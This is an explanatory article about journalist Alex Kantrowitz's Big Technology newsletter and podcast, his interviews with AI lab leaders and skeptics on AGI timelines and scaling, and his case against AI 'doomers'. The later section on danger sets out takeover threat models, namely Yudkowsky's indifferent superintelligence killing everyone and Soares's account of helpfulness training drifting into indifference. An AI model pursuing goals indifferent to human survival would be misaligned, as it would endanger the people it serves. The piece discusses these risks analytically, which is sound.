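# Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology coverage of AI labs and AGI debates

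## Who Alex Kantrowitz is and how Big Technology works

Alex Kantrowitz is an American technology journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology and hosts the Big Technology Podcast. He started both in 2020, after working as a reporter at BuzzFeed News, and he also appears on the business channel CNBC. At first he wrote mainly about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Artificial intelligence has since become a central subject, and he has interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the discussion in these interviews is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all or nearly all mental work. They discuss when it might arrive, how dangerous it might be, and whether investors will recover their money. He has also done long interviews with researchers who think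 those companies are mistaken.

### Advertising, then BuzzFeed News

Kantrowitz studied industrial and labor relations at Cornell University, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Alex Kantrowitz*. His first job was buying ads for New York City's Economic Development Corporation, which advertised only in print when he arrived. He told Chris Roush in *Q&A* (2020), an interview for the trade site Talking Biz News, that he moved a good part of that budget to LinkedIn, Facebook and Google. He then sold advertising software for a year while writing on the side for Forbes and Fortune, and found that he preferred writing to cold calling. He went on to work at Ad Age and then at BuzzFeed News in San Francisco, where he became a senior technology reporter.

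He often wrote there about how features that everybody used without thinking affected people. The clearest example is his article on the retweet, which BuzzFeed News published in July 2019. Its main source was Chris Wetherell, the developer who led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009 and who had come to regret it. Before the button existed, a user who wanted to pass on a post had to copy the text, paste it into a new window and type "RT" with the author's name. That took a few seconds, during which people looked at what they were sharing, and the button removed that pause. Facebook introduced its own version, the mobile share button, eight days after the 2012 US election, and put more links into its News Feed at around the same time.

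The evidence in the article is uneven. Kantrowitz cites the technologist Andy Baio's count of 316,669 tweets from Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the game industry, of which about 69% were retweets. The count describes how the campaign spread, but it can't show that the button made things worse without a matching figure for ordinary Twitter traffic. David Rand, who studied misinformation at MIT, offered "some evidence" that people who stop to think are better at telling true from false. The evidence about money is stronger. Advertisers counted on shares and retweets to carry their paid posts further at no extra cost, so the platforms had a reason to keep those features unchanged. Two years later, *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported from a leaked Facebook document that the company's own researchers had found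 that misinformation spread pervasively once a post was two shares away from its source.

He also worked on stories about what executives knew. In *Growth at Any Cost*, Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz (2018) published an internal memo from 2016 in which the Facebook vice president Andrew Bosworth warned that the product could get people killed, but defended the company's growth tactics, including "questionable contact importing practices", because Facebook connects people. Mark Zuckerberg responded in a statement, which The Next Web (2018) printed with the memo, that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. Another investigation, which Longform's *Alex Kantrowitz* page dates to February 2020, covered two Twitter employees who, according to an FBI complaint, had passed users' private information to Saudi Arabia. Kantrowitz told Roush that he wanted to know what Twitter's internal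 systems had let them see.

### *Always Day One*

In the same interview, Kantrowitz complained that business reporters cover "symptoms", meaning the day's news, and skip the "physiology", meaning how a company works inside. He tried to cover the physiology in *Always Day One*, which came out on 7 April 2020 and draws on 130 interviews, with people from Zuckerberg down to hourly workers. The title is Amazon's phrase for behaving like a startup that has nothing to protect. He argues that most large companies build an advantage and then defend it, while the tech giants have to keep replacing their own products because AI and cloud computing let competitors release new ones very fast.

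Automation also matters inside the companies. Much office work consists of keeping existing things running, and in Kantrowitz's account the tech giants handed much of that upkeep to software, which gave employees time to think up new products and build them. He expected the same tools to reach ordinary workplaces soon and to change work for the better for many people. He said this in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and it is an early sign of his later interest in what AI does inside a business and his fairly hopeful view of it.

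He told Roush that the companies were too powerful, and that either the government could regulate them or other firms could learn their methods and compete. He meant the book to help with the second. That remedy works only if culture keeps the giants on top. To the extent that they stay there by buying rivals or controlling the channels through which others must sell, a competitor who copies their culture will still lose.

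### The newsletter and the podcast

Kantrowitz left BuzzFeed in 2020, during the first months of the pandemic. The Business of Business (2021) dates the start of Big Technology to May of that year, while Roush (2020) reported the launch on 9 July. In Axios' *Pandemic spurs journalists to go it alone via email* (2020), Kantrowitz explained that many journalists had seen how quickly a newsroom's fortunes could change and preferred to run their own business. His opening statement on Big Technology described a one-person publication "not beholden to narrative, corporate interest, or ideology". He also promised not to accept embargoes, under which a company briefs reporters early if they agree to hold the story until a set time.

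The newsletter carries essays, reported profiles and notes on the week's news. The podcast followed on 21 August 2020. In *Introducing the Big Technology Podcast*, Kantrowitz (2020) wrote that candid talk about technology mostly happened in private and that he wanted to make it public. The podcast now has two kinds of episode. The midweek one is a long interview, usually with one guest. Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast* listing for February 2026 includes interviews with the writer Michael Pollan on whether AI can be conscious and, a week earlier, with two senior Google figures, Lila Ibrahim and James Manyika, on how Google DeepMind operates.

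On Fridays the show covers the news, and Kantrowitz usually discusses it with Ranjan Roy of the newsletter Margins. Guests sometimes join or fill in. The episode of 13 February 2026 featured Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and its title listed "Is Something Big Happening?", "AI Safety Apocalypse" and news about Anthropic. A week later the guest was Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, a software company that builds products on what AI labs sell. The topics were OpenAI's fundraising, an acquisition and whether AI makes workers more productive.

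Kantrowitz is also an on-air contributor at CNBC, according to his Reworked author biography, *Alex Kantrowitz*. His work there is short commentary that sometimes includes his own reporting. In a December 2025 segment, transcribed in Reportify's *Expect a fierce AI battle between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google* (2025), he said that OpenAI had focused on consumers but was turning to business customers, and mentioned a meeting that week between Altman and the heads of New York publications.

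Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* sign-up page listed over 161,000 subscribers in April 2026, without separating paid from free. He had claimed a little over 10,000 in November 2021, and by late 2023 Roush, in *Kantrowitz expands Big Technology*, reported a reach of more than 145,000. That jump is so steep that the 2021 and 2023 figures may not measure the same thing, but either way most of the growth came before 2024.

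### Money and access

Big Technology was free at first and relied largely on advertising. Kantrowitz introduced paid subscriptions on 24 October 2023, at a launch price of $90 a year. *Big Technology Is Going Paid With Deeper Coverage and New Features* (Kantrowitz, 2023) announced a panel of experts, a column about Amazon by former employee Kristi Coulter and a second podcast. A year later, in *Looking Back*, Kantrowitz (2024) wrote that he added subscriptions because the market for newsletter ads had begun to cool and he worried that the publication wouldn't last, though he had hated the idea of asking loyal readers for money.

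Sponsors still pay for part of Big Technology. Kantrowitz's *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier*, the edition of 26 June 2026, includes an item labeled "Sponsor" for Hyland, a business software company. The item advertises a Big Technology Podcast conversation, held at Hyland's own conference, in which Hyland's chief executive, product chief and one of its customers explain why companies need what Hyland sells. Newsletter readers can see that this is an advertisement, but the conversation appears under the same podcast name as Kantrowitz's interviews with the heads of AI labs.

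He has also appeared at the companies' own events. Google had him interview Hassabis on stage at its I/O developer conference in May 2025 and advertised the session as a "visionary conversation". Google Cloud's *Alex Kantrowitz* page lists him as a speaker at another company event. Fast Company's *Alex Kantrowitz* entry lists him as a webinar speaker under FastCo Works, the magazine's sponsored-content studio. The speaker listings don't show whether anyone paid him.

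Kantrowitz held his own event, the Big Technology AI Summit, on 18 June 2026 at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, days after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, was the closing speaker. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's product lab, spoke before him, and the full line-up from Big Technology (2026) also includes Levie, the security expert Alex Stamos, a partner from the accounting firm PwC, and reporters from Reuters, Wired and The Information. Kantrowitz capped attendance at 200 to 250 people, according to Big Technology's *Join Greg Brockman, Aravind Srinivas, Aaron Levie, and More* (2026). Early tickets on Big Technology's event page cost $100, so a full house at that price would have brought in at most $25,000. The draft schedule from Big Technology (2026) reserved twenty minutes for a sponsor, and prospective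 sponsors were to write to Kantrowitz himself. Newspapers have separate departments for selling sponsorship and conducting interviews, but in a business this small Kantrowitz does both.

Kantrowitz has spoken about the relationship between journalists and the companies they cover, mostly before AI became his main subject. "Journalists aren't supposed to be friends with businesses. They're there as a check," he said in July 2020 on a podcast from Every, adding that the two sides need not hate each other. He has also asked other reporters whether the tech press was too critical, as the industry complained. Brian Merchant of OneZero told him that companies had got used to gentler treatment, according to an excerpt published by Talking Biz News. Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all gave him official interviews for his book, and at each he also talked to people the company had not put forward.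 Apple refused, but he told Roush he didn't mind, because "I really don't believe you need access".

That rule is harder to follow on an interview show. A reporter can write a chapter about Apple without Apple's help, but an hour-long interview with Sam Altman needs his agreement, and he can decline the next invitation. Interviews with outside critics and former employees partly make up for this. The site chose the praise on its sign-up page, which comes from other newsletter writers. One of them, Casey Newton of Platformer, credits Kantrowitz with "genuine curiosity" and a sense of context, and was one of the podcast's first guests.

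Kantrowitz has a direct stake in one AI story, the technology's effect on people who publish for a living. When a search engine answers a question with an AI summary, fewer readers click through to the source, and publishers have responded by licensing their archives to AI companies or suing them. In *Will AI Slop Kill the Creator Economy?*, an article on TheWrap's *Alex Kantrowitz* page, he concludes that cheap machine-made content threatens only a small segment of online creators. He may well be right, but he reaches his own readers by email and podcast, so a surge in such content or a fall in search traffic probably hurts him less than it hurts a site that depends on passing visitors.

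### The terms his guests use

AGI has no agreed test. The definition above, AI that matches humans across all or nearly all mental work, doesn't specify which humans (an average person or the best in each field) or whether the system must learn new work on the job, as an employee does. Two guests who expect much the same machines can therefore give dates for AGI that are many years apart. Superintelligence, the next step up, is AI that exceeds what any human can do mentally.

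The systems under discussion are mostly large language models. Engineers build one by having a program predict the next token, a unit of about three quarters of a word, throughout an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training process adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right tokens a little more likely. Further training rewards useful answers and correct solutions to problems. To reply to a user, the finished model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next. The same loop can write a computer program or operate other software, which allows the model to work as an "agent" that carries out tasks.

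Scaling laws describe how language models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. In the simplest form, the prediction error L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power and α is a small number that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much computing power again. This pattern gives companies a reason to expect returns from larger models, and it also explains why each step costs so much more than the last. But the laws only cover error in predicting text, and they don't specify how low that error must be for a model to do a lawyer's or a scientist's job.

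## How close is AGI? What lab leaders and skeptics told him

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, trusts scaling laws more than any other lab leader Kantrowitz has interviewed. Kantrowitz traced the reasons in a July 2025 profile for Big Technology. Amodei, who had studied physics and biology, joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014 and began working on speech recognition. As his team added data and computing power and made its models larger, the results improved along what he calls "very smooth trends". He saw the same pattern with text at OpenAI. GPT-2 was essentially OpenAI's first GPT model made ten times bigger, and it wrote much better. GPT-3, a project Amodei led, was a hundredfold step up from GPT-2 and used at least half of the company's computing power. Its ability to write code, summarize and translate surprised outside researchers.

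Amodei expects the scaling trend to continue because it held in speech and then in text, across roughly a thousandfold increase in scale. He also thinks exponential growth fools people, because two years before it "goes totally crazy", it looks as if it is only starting. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Kantrowitz that progress might even speed up, because training AI models is knowledge work, and a system that could do all knowledge work could also build its successor. Kaplan thought such an intelligence explosion might be two or three years away, or might take much longer. Kantrowitz cautioned in the profile that the scaling laws are "really more of an observation", and that Amodei was not completely certain.

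By the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI was sure that text models would lead to AGI. "It is going to go to AGI", he said in the interview Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to put scarce computing power into its GPT models. "Text" is a loose term for these models, since the same architecture also handles speech and makes the images in ChatGPT. Brockman's most striking evidence was that a physicist had given OpenAI's model a problem after working on it for some time, and had a solution twelve hours later. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one kind of model. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", and said that a company has to make a bet.

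Someone can believe in scaling without expecting AGI soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, appeared on the Big Technology podcast in April 2025. According to the episode's chapter titles, he said both that models were far from diminishing returns and that AGI was a decade away.

### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had won the Turing Award for work that modern AI depends on. In March 2025, he told Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. He dismissed Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" in a data center as "complete BS". He thought the models lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

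LeCun bases part of his case on a calculation. A typical large model learns from about 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry around two megabytes a second, so the child has also taken in about 10^14 bytes. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence. The numbers are right, but they measure raw signal, and one second of video looks much like the next, while text is a condensed record of what people have learned. The comparison is good evidence that children learn differently from language models, but weaker evidence that a model can't reach the same abilities another way.

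LeCun's more specific, technical objection is that a language model can give a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens it chooses from, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He therefore wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next. In his design, called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), neural networks summarize both a full video and a copy with part of it hidden. Another network then learns to predict the full video's summary from the summary of the masked copy. Such a system can predict that a pen standing on its tip will fall and ignore the direction, which is unpredictable. A machine with this kind of "world model" could work out the consequences of an action before taking it.

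LeCun also said that existing models were good at retrieving known solutions but not at finding solutions to new problems. "Reasoning" models, he argued, only generate many candidate answers and let a separate system pick one. He compared this to writing a program by producing instructions more or less at random and checking which version works. In April 2026 he still regarded language models as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), and his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative.

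Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had been making a similar complaint for longer. He published the essay "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall" in 2022, and in Fortune (2025) he recalled that Altman, Musk and LeCun himself had ridiculed it. In his May interview with Kantrowitz, Big Technology Podcast's *Is AI Scaling Dead?* (2025), he argued that companies had mistaken short-term patterns for universal laws, according to a getAbstract summary. He added that gains in math and coding often relied on synthetic problems with known solutions, which help less when the task is ambiguous.

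Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic. By 2026, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that the labs had quietly started doing this, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. That may be true, but it makes his position hard to test. If a language model surrounded by ordinary software reaches AGI, both Marcus and Brockman can claim they were right, because the system would include a language model but not be purely one.

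Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, holds a view between those of the two camps. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that large models would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be the only component. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* that Hassabis leaned toward thinking AGI would need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning.

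In *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025), Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's chess and Go programs played at about master level without searching ahead. Searching ahead added more than 600 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version would take about 97% of the points in a match between the two. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who joined the interview unannounced, guessed that better algorithms would matter even more than extra computing power, as they had in simulations of gravity.

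### Kantrowitz's own tests and doubts

Kantrowitz had wondered about a limit to LLM progress before most of these conversations. In his 2024 commentary for TheWrap, *Are LLMs About To Hit A Wall?*, he reported that Meta had trained its Llama 3 models with about ten times the data and a hundred times the computing power of Llama 2. Afterward, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, told him it was unclear whether the models needed more scaling or more work on the later stages of training. A year later, in the Amodei profile, Kantrowitz raised the possibility of a plateau that wipes out investors, which he said believers in AI don't like to discuss.

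Kantrowitz also tests the models himself. In an earlier episode, LeCun had him ask ChatGPT what happens when someone holds a sheet of paper horizontally in both hands and lets go with the left. ChatGPT answered that the paper would float toward the left hand, and Kantrowitz read this out and believed it. He asked again before the March 2025 interview and got a correct answer. LeCun was unimpressed, because OpenAI might have trained the model on that question and there are endless others like it. Kantrowitz had also asked for videos. One convincingly showed a man on a chair kicking his legs, but Kantrowitz concluded "Yann wins again" when he asked for a car driving into a haystack and got a haystack emerging from the hood of a parked car.

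Tests like these can prove that a weakness exists but can't measure how common it is. Hassabis has proposed judging AGI by how long it takes to find a flaw. In May 2025 he said that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, but that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in a real AGI.

By January 2026 Kantrowitz had changed his emphasis. He told Hassabis that the questions about AI progress tailing off "seem to have been settled for now". Hassabis replied that DeepMind had never had those questions. Kantrowitz's remaining objection was that the models have "goldfish brain". A model can search the web and use what it finds while that text is in front of it, but its internal numbers don't change, so it learns nothing lasting. Hassabis agreed. Google was starting to personalize its assistant with users' data, but he wanted a method that "actually changes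 the model over time", and nobody had found one.

Altman's plans for ChatGPT don't fill this gap. He promised "infinite, perfect memory" in the interview behind Kantrowitz's *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, but an assistant that remembers all of a user's emails won't necessarily get better at its job. Altman seems to accept that memory and improvement are different. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, he acknowledged that models can't notice what they don't know, learn it overnight and come back improved.

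Kantrowitz's coverage of agents gave him reasons to take the optimists seriously. He told Brockman that December 2025 was when letting a machine write code for hours without interruption went from theory to something people trusted. Brockman said new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. That is an executive's estimate of his own product, but he gave the example of a website that had taken him four hours of prompting earlier in 2025 and now took a single request. An OpenAI employee had told Kantrowitz about a user whose coding agent, Codex, built a plugin for Adobe Premiere and started editing a video. Kantrowitz also pressed Brockman on his remark that people who direct huge fleets of agents may lose their "pulse on the problem". Brockman called it a mixed bag and said users could not hand over responsibility along with the work.

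### What counts as AGI

Altman would rather stop using the term AGI, which he told Kantrowitz in December 2025 is "very under-defined", a line Hiner highlighted in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. He proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*) and move on to superintelligence. He suggested that a system would count as superintelligent if it could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president, head of a major company or leader of a very large lab.

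A month later, at Davos, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he agreed. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis said. He argued that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", because it has always had a scientific definition: a system with every cognitive ability humans have. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did. Solving a hard equation or proving a conjecture would not be enough. He also included physical skill, pointing to elite athletes.

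Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do all of that would be superintelligent. "Of course not," Hassabis answered, because individual humans had done these things. Einstein and Feynman found new theories with ordinary human brains. Hassabis reserved the term "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

The objection is stronger than the reply suggests. Each item on Hassabis's list has a human precedent, but nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete at once. Hassabis had addressed this in May 2025, when he said his standard was the human brain's architecture and what the best people in history had done with it, rather than any one brain. That definition is coherent, and useful for a scientist who wants to know whether machines can match the brain in principle, but under it a system could outperform every living person at nearly every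 job and still not count as AGI.

Brockman's bar is much lower. He expects AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer but is still "jagged", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at some simple ones. He put OpenAI 70–80% of the way there, though he admitted that drawing the line was more of a vibe than science. The table converts what Kantrowitz's guests told him into calendar years.

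| Guest and date | What they were predicting | Their estimate | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| LeCun, March 2025 | A new kind of AI in practical use | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Suleyman, April 2025 | AGI | A decade | About 2035 |
| Hassabis, May 2025 | Everything the best human brains have done | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
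| Altman, December 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | Arguably already here | 2025 or earlier |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | The same, with physical skill | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | The next couple of years | About 2028 |

Hassabis's dates moved later during a year of rapid progress. The transcript in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025) confirms the first figure. Kantrowitz suggested a couple of years, and Hassabis said "probably three to five". Four months later, while answering a question about whether AI needs emotions, Hassabis mentioned five to ten in passing and gave no reason for the change. A new definition can't explain much of it, because in January 2025 he already required all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent theories. The later date also doesn't mean he expects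 little to change in the next few years. In the fuller version of the Davos interview, Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis said AI was "clearly going to be the most transformative technology in human history" and wondered aloud whether the timeline was two years or five.

### How the arguments hold up

LeCun expected diminishing returns from scaling because, he said on the Big Technology Podcast, developers had already trained their models on nearly all the public text on the internet, and producing more data was becoming very expensive. Hassabis granted in January 2026 that there was "some truth" in the worry about data, but he told Kantrowitz that DeepMind was still getting gains from existing designs in both initial training and later stages. Brockman also defended initial training, arguing that a better base model learns faster afterward and makes fewer mistakes.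 Hassabis and Brockman speak for companies that sell these models, so their word is weaker evidence than published measurements.

Even if the scaling laws hold, they imply steady progress, not the faster progress Kaplan described. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year. Under the simple scaling law, it would have to grow sixteenfold (4^2) a year to double the rate at which the error falls. No company could keep that up for long, so a lasting acceleration would have to come mostly from better methods or data. This is a reason to take seriously Brin's guess about algorithms and Hassabis's insistence on pursuing scale and new ideas together.

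LeCun's claim that language models can't solve new problems already looked doubtful by early 2026. The physicist in Brockman's story felt that people might never have solved his problem. Hassabis acknowledged that AI was solving Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The AI Corner, mathematicians had also begun to report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was changing how they worked on proofs.

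These cases don't meet Hassabis's bar, because he asked for new conjectures and theories, and people had already posed these problems. He told Kantrowitz that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems a system solved. But solving and inventing are less distinct than he suggests, because a hard proof can depend on a method nobody had thought of, and a mathematician who found such a method would get credit for originality.

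Such results were also most likely to appear first in mathematics. Kantrowitz had asked Brockman why AI hadn't yet produced surprising creative leaps in every field, like move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against a Go champion. Brockman replied that the labs had become very good at training models on tasks they could measure, such as math and programming, where a "perfect verifier" exists, and that a poem is much harder to grade. Marcus had complained about the same dependence on problems with known answers. A computer can check a proof line by line, but testing a new theory of physics requires experiments, so success in mathematics is only partial evidence about the Einstein test.

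Continual learning has progressed least. Training a neural network on new material overwrites what it learned before, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the forgetting "totally curable" and estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, so they still regard the problem as unsolved. How much this delays AGI depends on the definition. AGI as Brockman defines it could arrive with models that stay fixed but consult good notes. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence", and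 by his standard a system that can't learn on the job lacks the most important ability.

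## Is AI dangerous? His case against the doomers and the replies to it

In 2023, Kantrowitz doubted that language models were powerful enough to threaten humanity, and he was suspicious of the companies that warned they might. He made his case that November in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a column in TheWrap that also ran on Big Technology. "Doomer" is a usually disparaging word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.

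### The 2023 column

President Biden had issued an executive order on AI the week before, and several prominent researchers had begun to object to the doomers' influence. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, called licenses for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea". LeCun accused Max Tegmark, a physicist behind an open letter calling for a pause in AI research, of risking "catastrophe" by holding up progress. Kantrowitz sided with them because he thought the case that AI could cause extinction was thin, and that the companies promoting it stood to gain.

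As an example of a thinly supported argument, Kantrowitz cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the column gets the name wrong). Yudkowsky told a TED audience that he expected a smarter and "uncaring" machine to find a quick, reliable way to kill everyone. Kantrowitz objected that Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how or why it would.

The objection that Yudkowsky can't say how the machine would kill people is weak, because an amateur who plays the world chess champion can't foresee the winning moves but can still predict the result. Yudkowsky does have to defend his premise that the machine would be that much smarter than people and would have aims incompatible with their survival. He has said more elsewhere about why it would kill people. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic, quotes his main analogy, in which people who build a skyscraper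 over an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants". Newport explains in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that, on this view, the machines would kill people through indifference, without needing to be hostile.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, used an analogy from evolution on the podcast Clearer Thinking to explain why a model trained to be helpful could end up indifferent. A taste for fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but after they learned to manufacture food, the same taste led them to Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what evolution selected for and what people wanted became a large one once technology gave them more options. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way. The analogy shows how training can go wrong but not how often it will, and developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model and retrain it. Still, it gives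 a reason to think a model could become indifferent, and the column doesn't address it.

Kantrowitz also argued on technical grounds that the talk of doom looked overblown, because a new paper had indicated that language models can't do much beyond their training. He quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in support, but Narayanan said only that the "gravy train" would end soon if the models' surprising abilities came solely from their training data.

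### Who gains from a warning

In 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kantrowitz argued that such alarm pushes politicians toward strict oversight. Big companies have compliance departments to handle such oversight, but startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, do not. The rules would then protect the leading companies from competitors, which is called regulatory capture. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, told Kantrowitz that doomers might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Ng accused large companies of creating the fear on purpose.

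The venture capital firm a16z made a similar argument with an example from Prohibition, when sincere Baptists and bootleggers who would profit both wanted alcohol banned. Kantrowitz allowed that the doomers could be like the Baptists and might have reached their conclusions in good faith. He wrote that worrying about AI safety "isn't wrongheaded" and that the labs were perhaps not consciously trying to block competition. But he thought the companies' interest was "probably why you're hearing so much about AI destroying the world". He also recalled Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, who had professed to be saving the world through "effective altruism", a movement that tries to do the most good with its money.

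If he is right about the motives, a lab's chief executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, so the warning isn't evidence of danger or of safety. A reader should look at the arguments instead. Many of those came from people with no lab to protect, such as Yudkowsky and the academic Yoshua Bengio. The critics in the column had interests too. Tan's accelerator funds startups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away.

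The motive is also open to question, because most heads of the largest technology companies were playing down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in the month of the column that he had never worried about the technology. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but by November 2023 he was saying that he didn't expect extinction. Fear may have helped him attract money early on and later become a nuisance, but that is different from Kantrowitz's theory that fear benefits companies that are already ahead.

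A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the most powerful models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies' opposition is evidence against the claim that strict rules benefit them. A narrower version of the claim could still be true, because a company can welcome regulation in general and oppose every bill it didn't write.

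### Jobs, companions and the end of the world

Kantrowitz used that narrower version in an interview with Big Think, which was online by November 2024. The site Freethink reprinted it as *Technology expert tells us why the AI "doomer" narrative is all wrong*, a title blunter than anything he says in the interview. He said that Facebook and Google could comply more easily than smaller companies with rules they had helped draft. Facebook is an odd example, since Zuckerberg and LeCun were among the most prominent people dismissing the danger.

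Kantrowitz said there was "a very low chance that AI will destroy the world anytime soon". He argued that language models could summarize a PDF, but nobody was giving them nuclear codes, and even the best human hackers couldn't get access to weapons of mass destruction. He based this on conversations with people who were putting AI into practice. They can speak reliably about what the products of 2024 could do, but they know much less about what the labs will build next. His claim also covers only the near term. Yudkowsky's argument is about machines far smarter than people, so Yudkowsky could agree that the chatbots of 2024 were harmless.

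Kantrowitz also told Big Think that AI "cannot really generalize beyond its training data" and wouldn't come up with new schools of thought. Narayanan had said this conditionally, but Kantrowitz left out the "if". AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim, although solving a problem that people posed is not the same as creating a new school of thought.

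He said that "we have little to fear about our jobs being taken by AI". The same Big Think article opens by reporting that freelance copywriters and graphic designers were getting fewer jobs and much lower pay. About six months later, Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Some coverage exaggerated his prediction by leaving out "entry-level". For example, the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported it as half of all white-collar jobs.

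Both views can be right for a while. If companies stop hiring beginners, people who already have jobs keep them, and a count of layoffs misses the change. It is more useful to compare new graduates' hiring in work that AI does well with their hiring elsewhere. Layoff counts can also overstate AI's effect, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Kantrowitz seems to have become less certain. His notes for his podcast of 8 May 2026 list the topics "Are AI layoffs a real thing or cope?" and whether the layoffs were happening because the AI *wasn't* working.

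The harm he took most seriously in the Big Think interview was emotional. He said many people had already fallen in love with chatbots, and he thought suddenly losing one would "scar people". A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that a user thinks of as a partner, and the user has no say. He returned to the subject in May 2026 with Joanna Stern, a former Wall Street Journal columnist who had taken a 48-hour road trip with an AI boyfriend. She found such relationships tempting, and they discussed how chatbots' flattery might affect the way people treat each other.

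### Amodei and the word "doomer"

Kantrowitz's July 2025 profile of Amodei drew on more than two dozen interviews with him and his friends, colleagues and competitors. Kantrowitz began the accompanying podcast by asking, "What's gotten into you?" By then Amodei had called for controls on chip exports to China and attacked a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Amodei told Kantrowitz, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer." Amodei's father died of an illness in 2006, and within about four years its cure rate had risen from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei said this had taught him how much harm delay can do. He said he warned about risks "so that we don't have to slow down," because the labs can keep building if safety research keeps up. But he would want to slow down a lot if models got a few years ahead and the only methods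 for steering them were still those of 2025.

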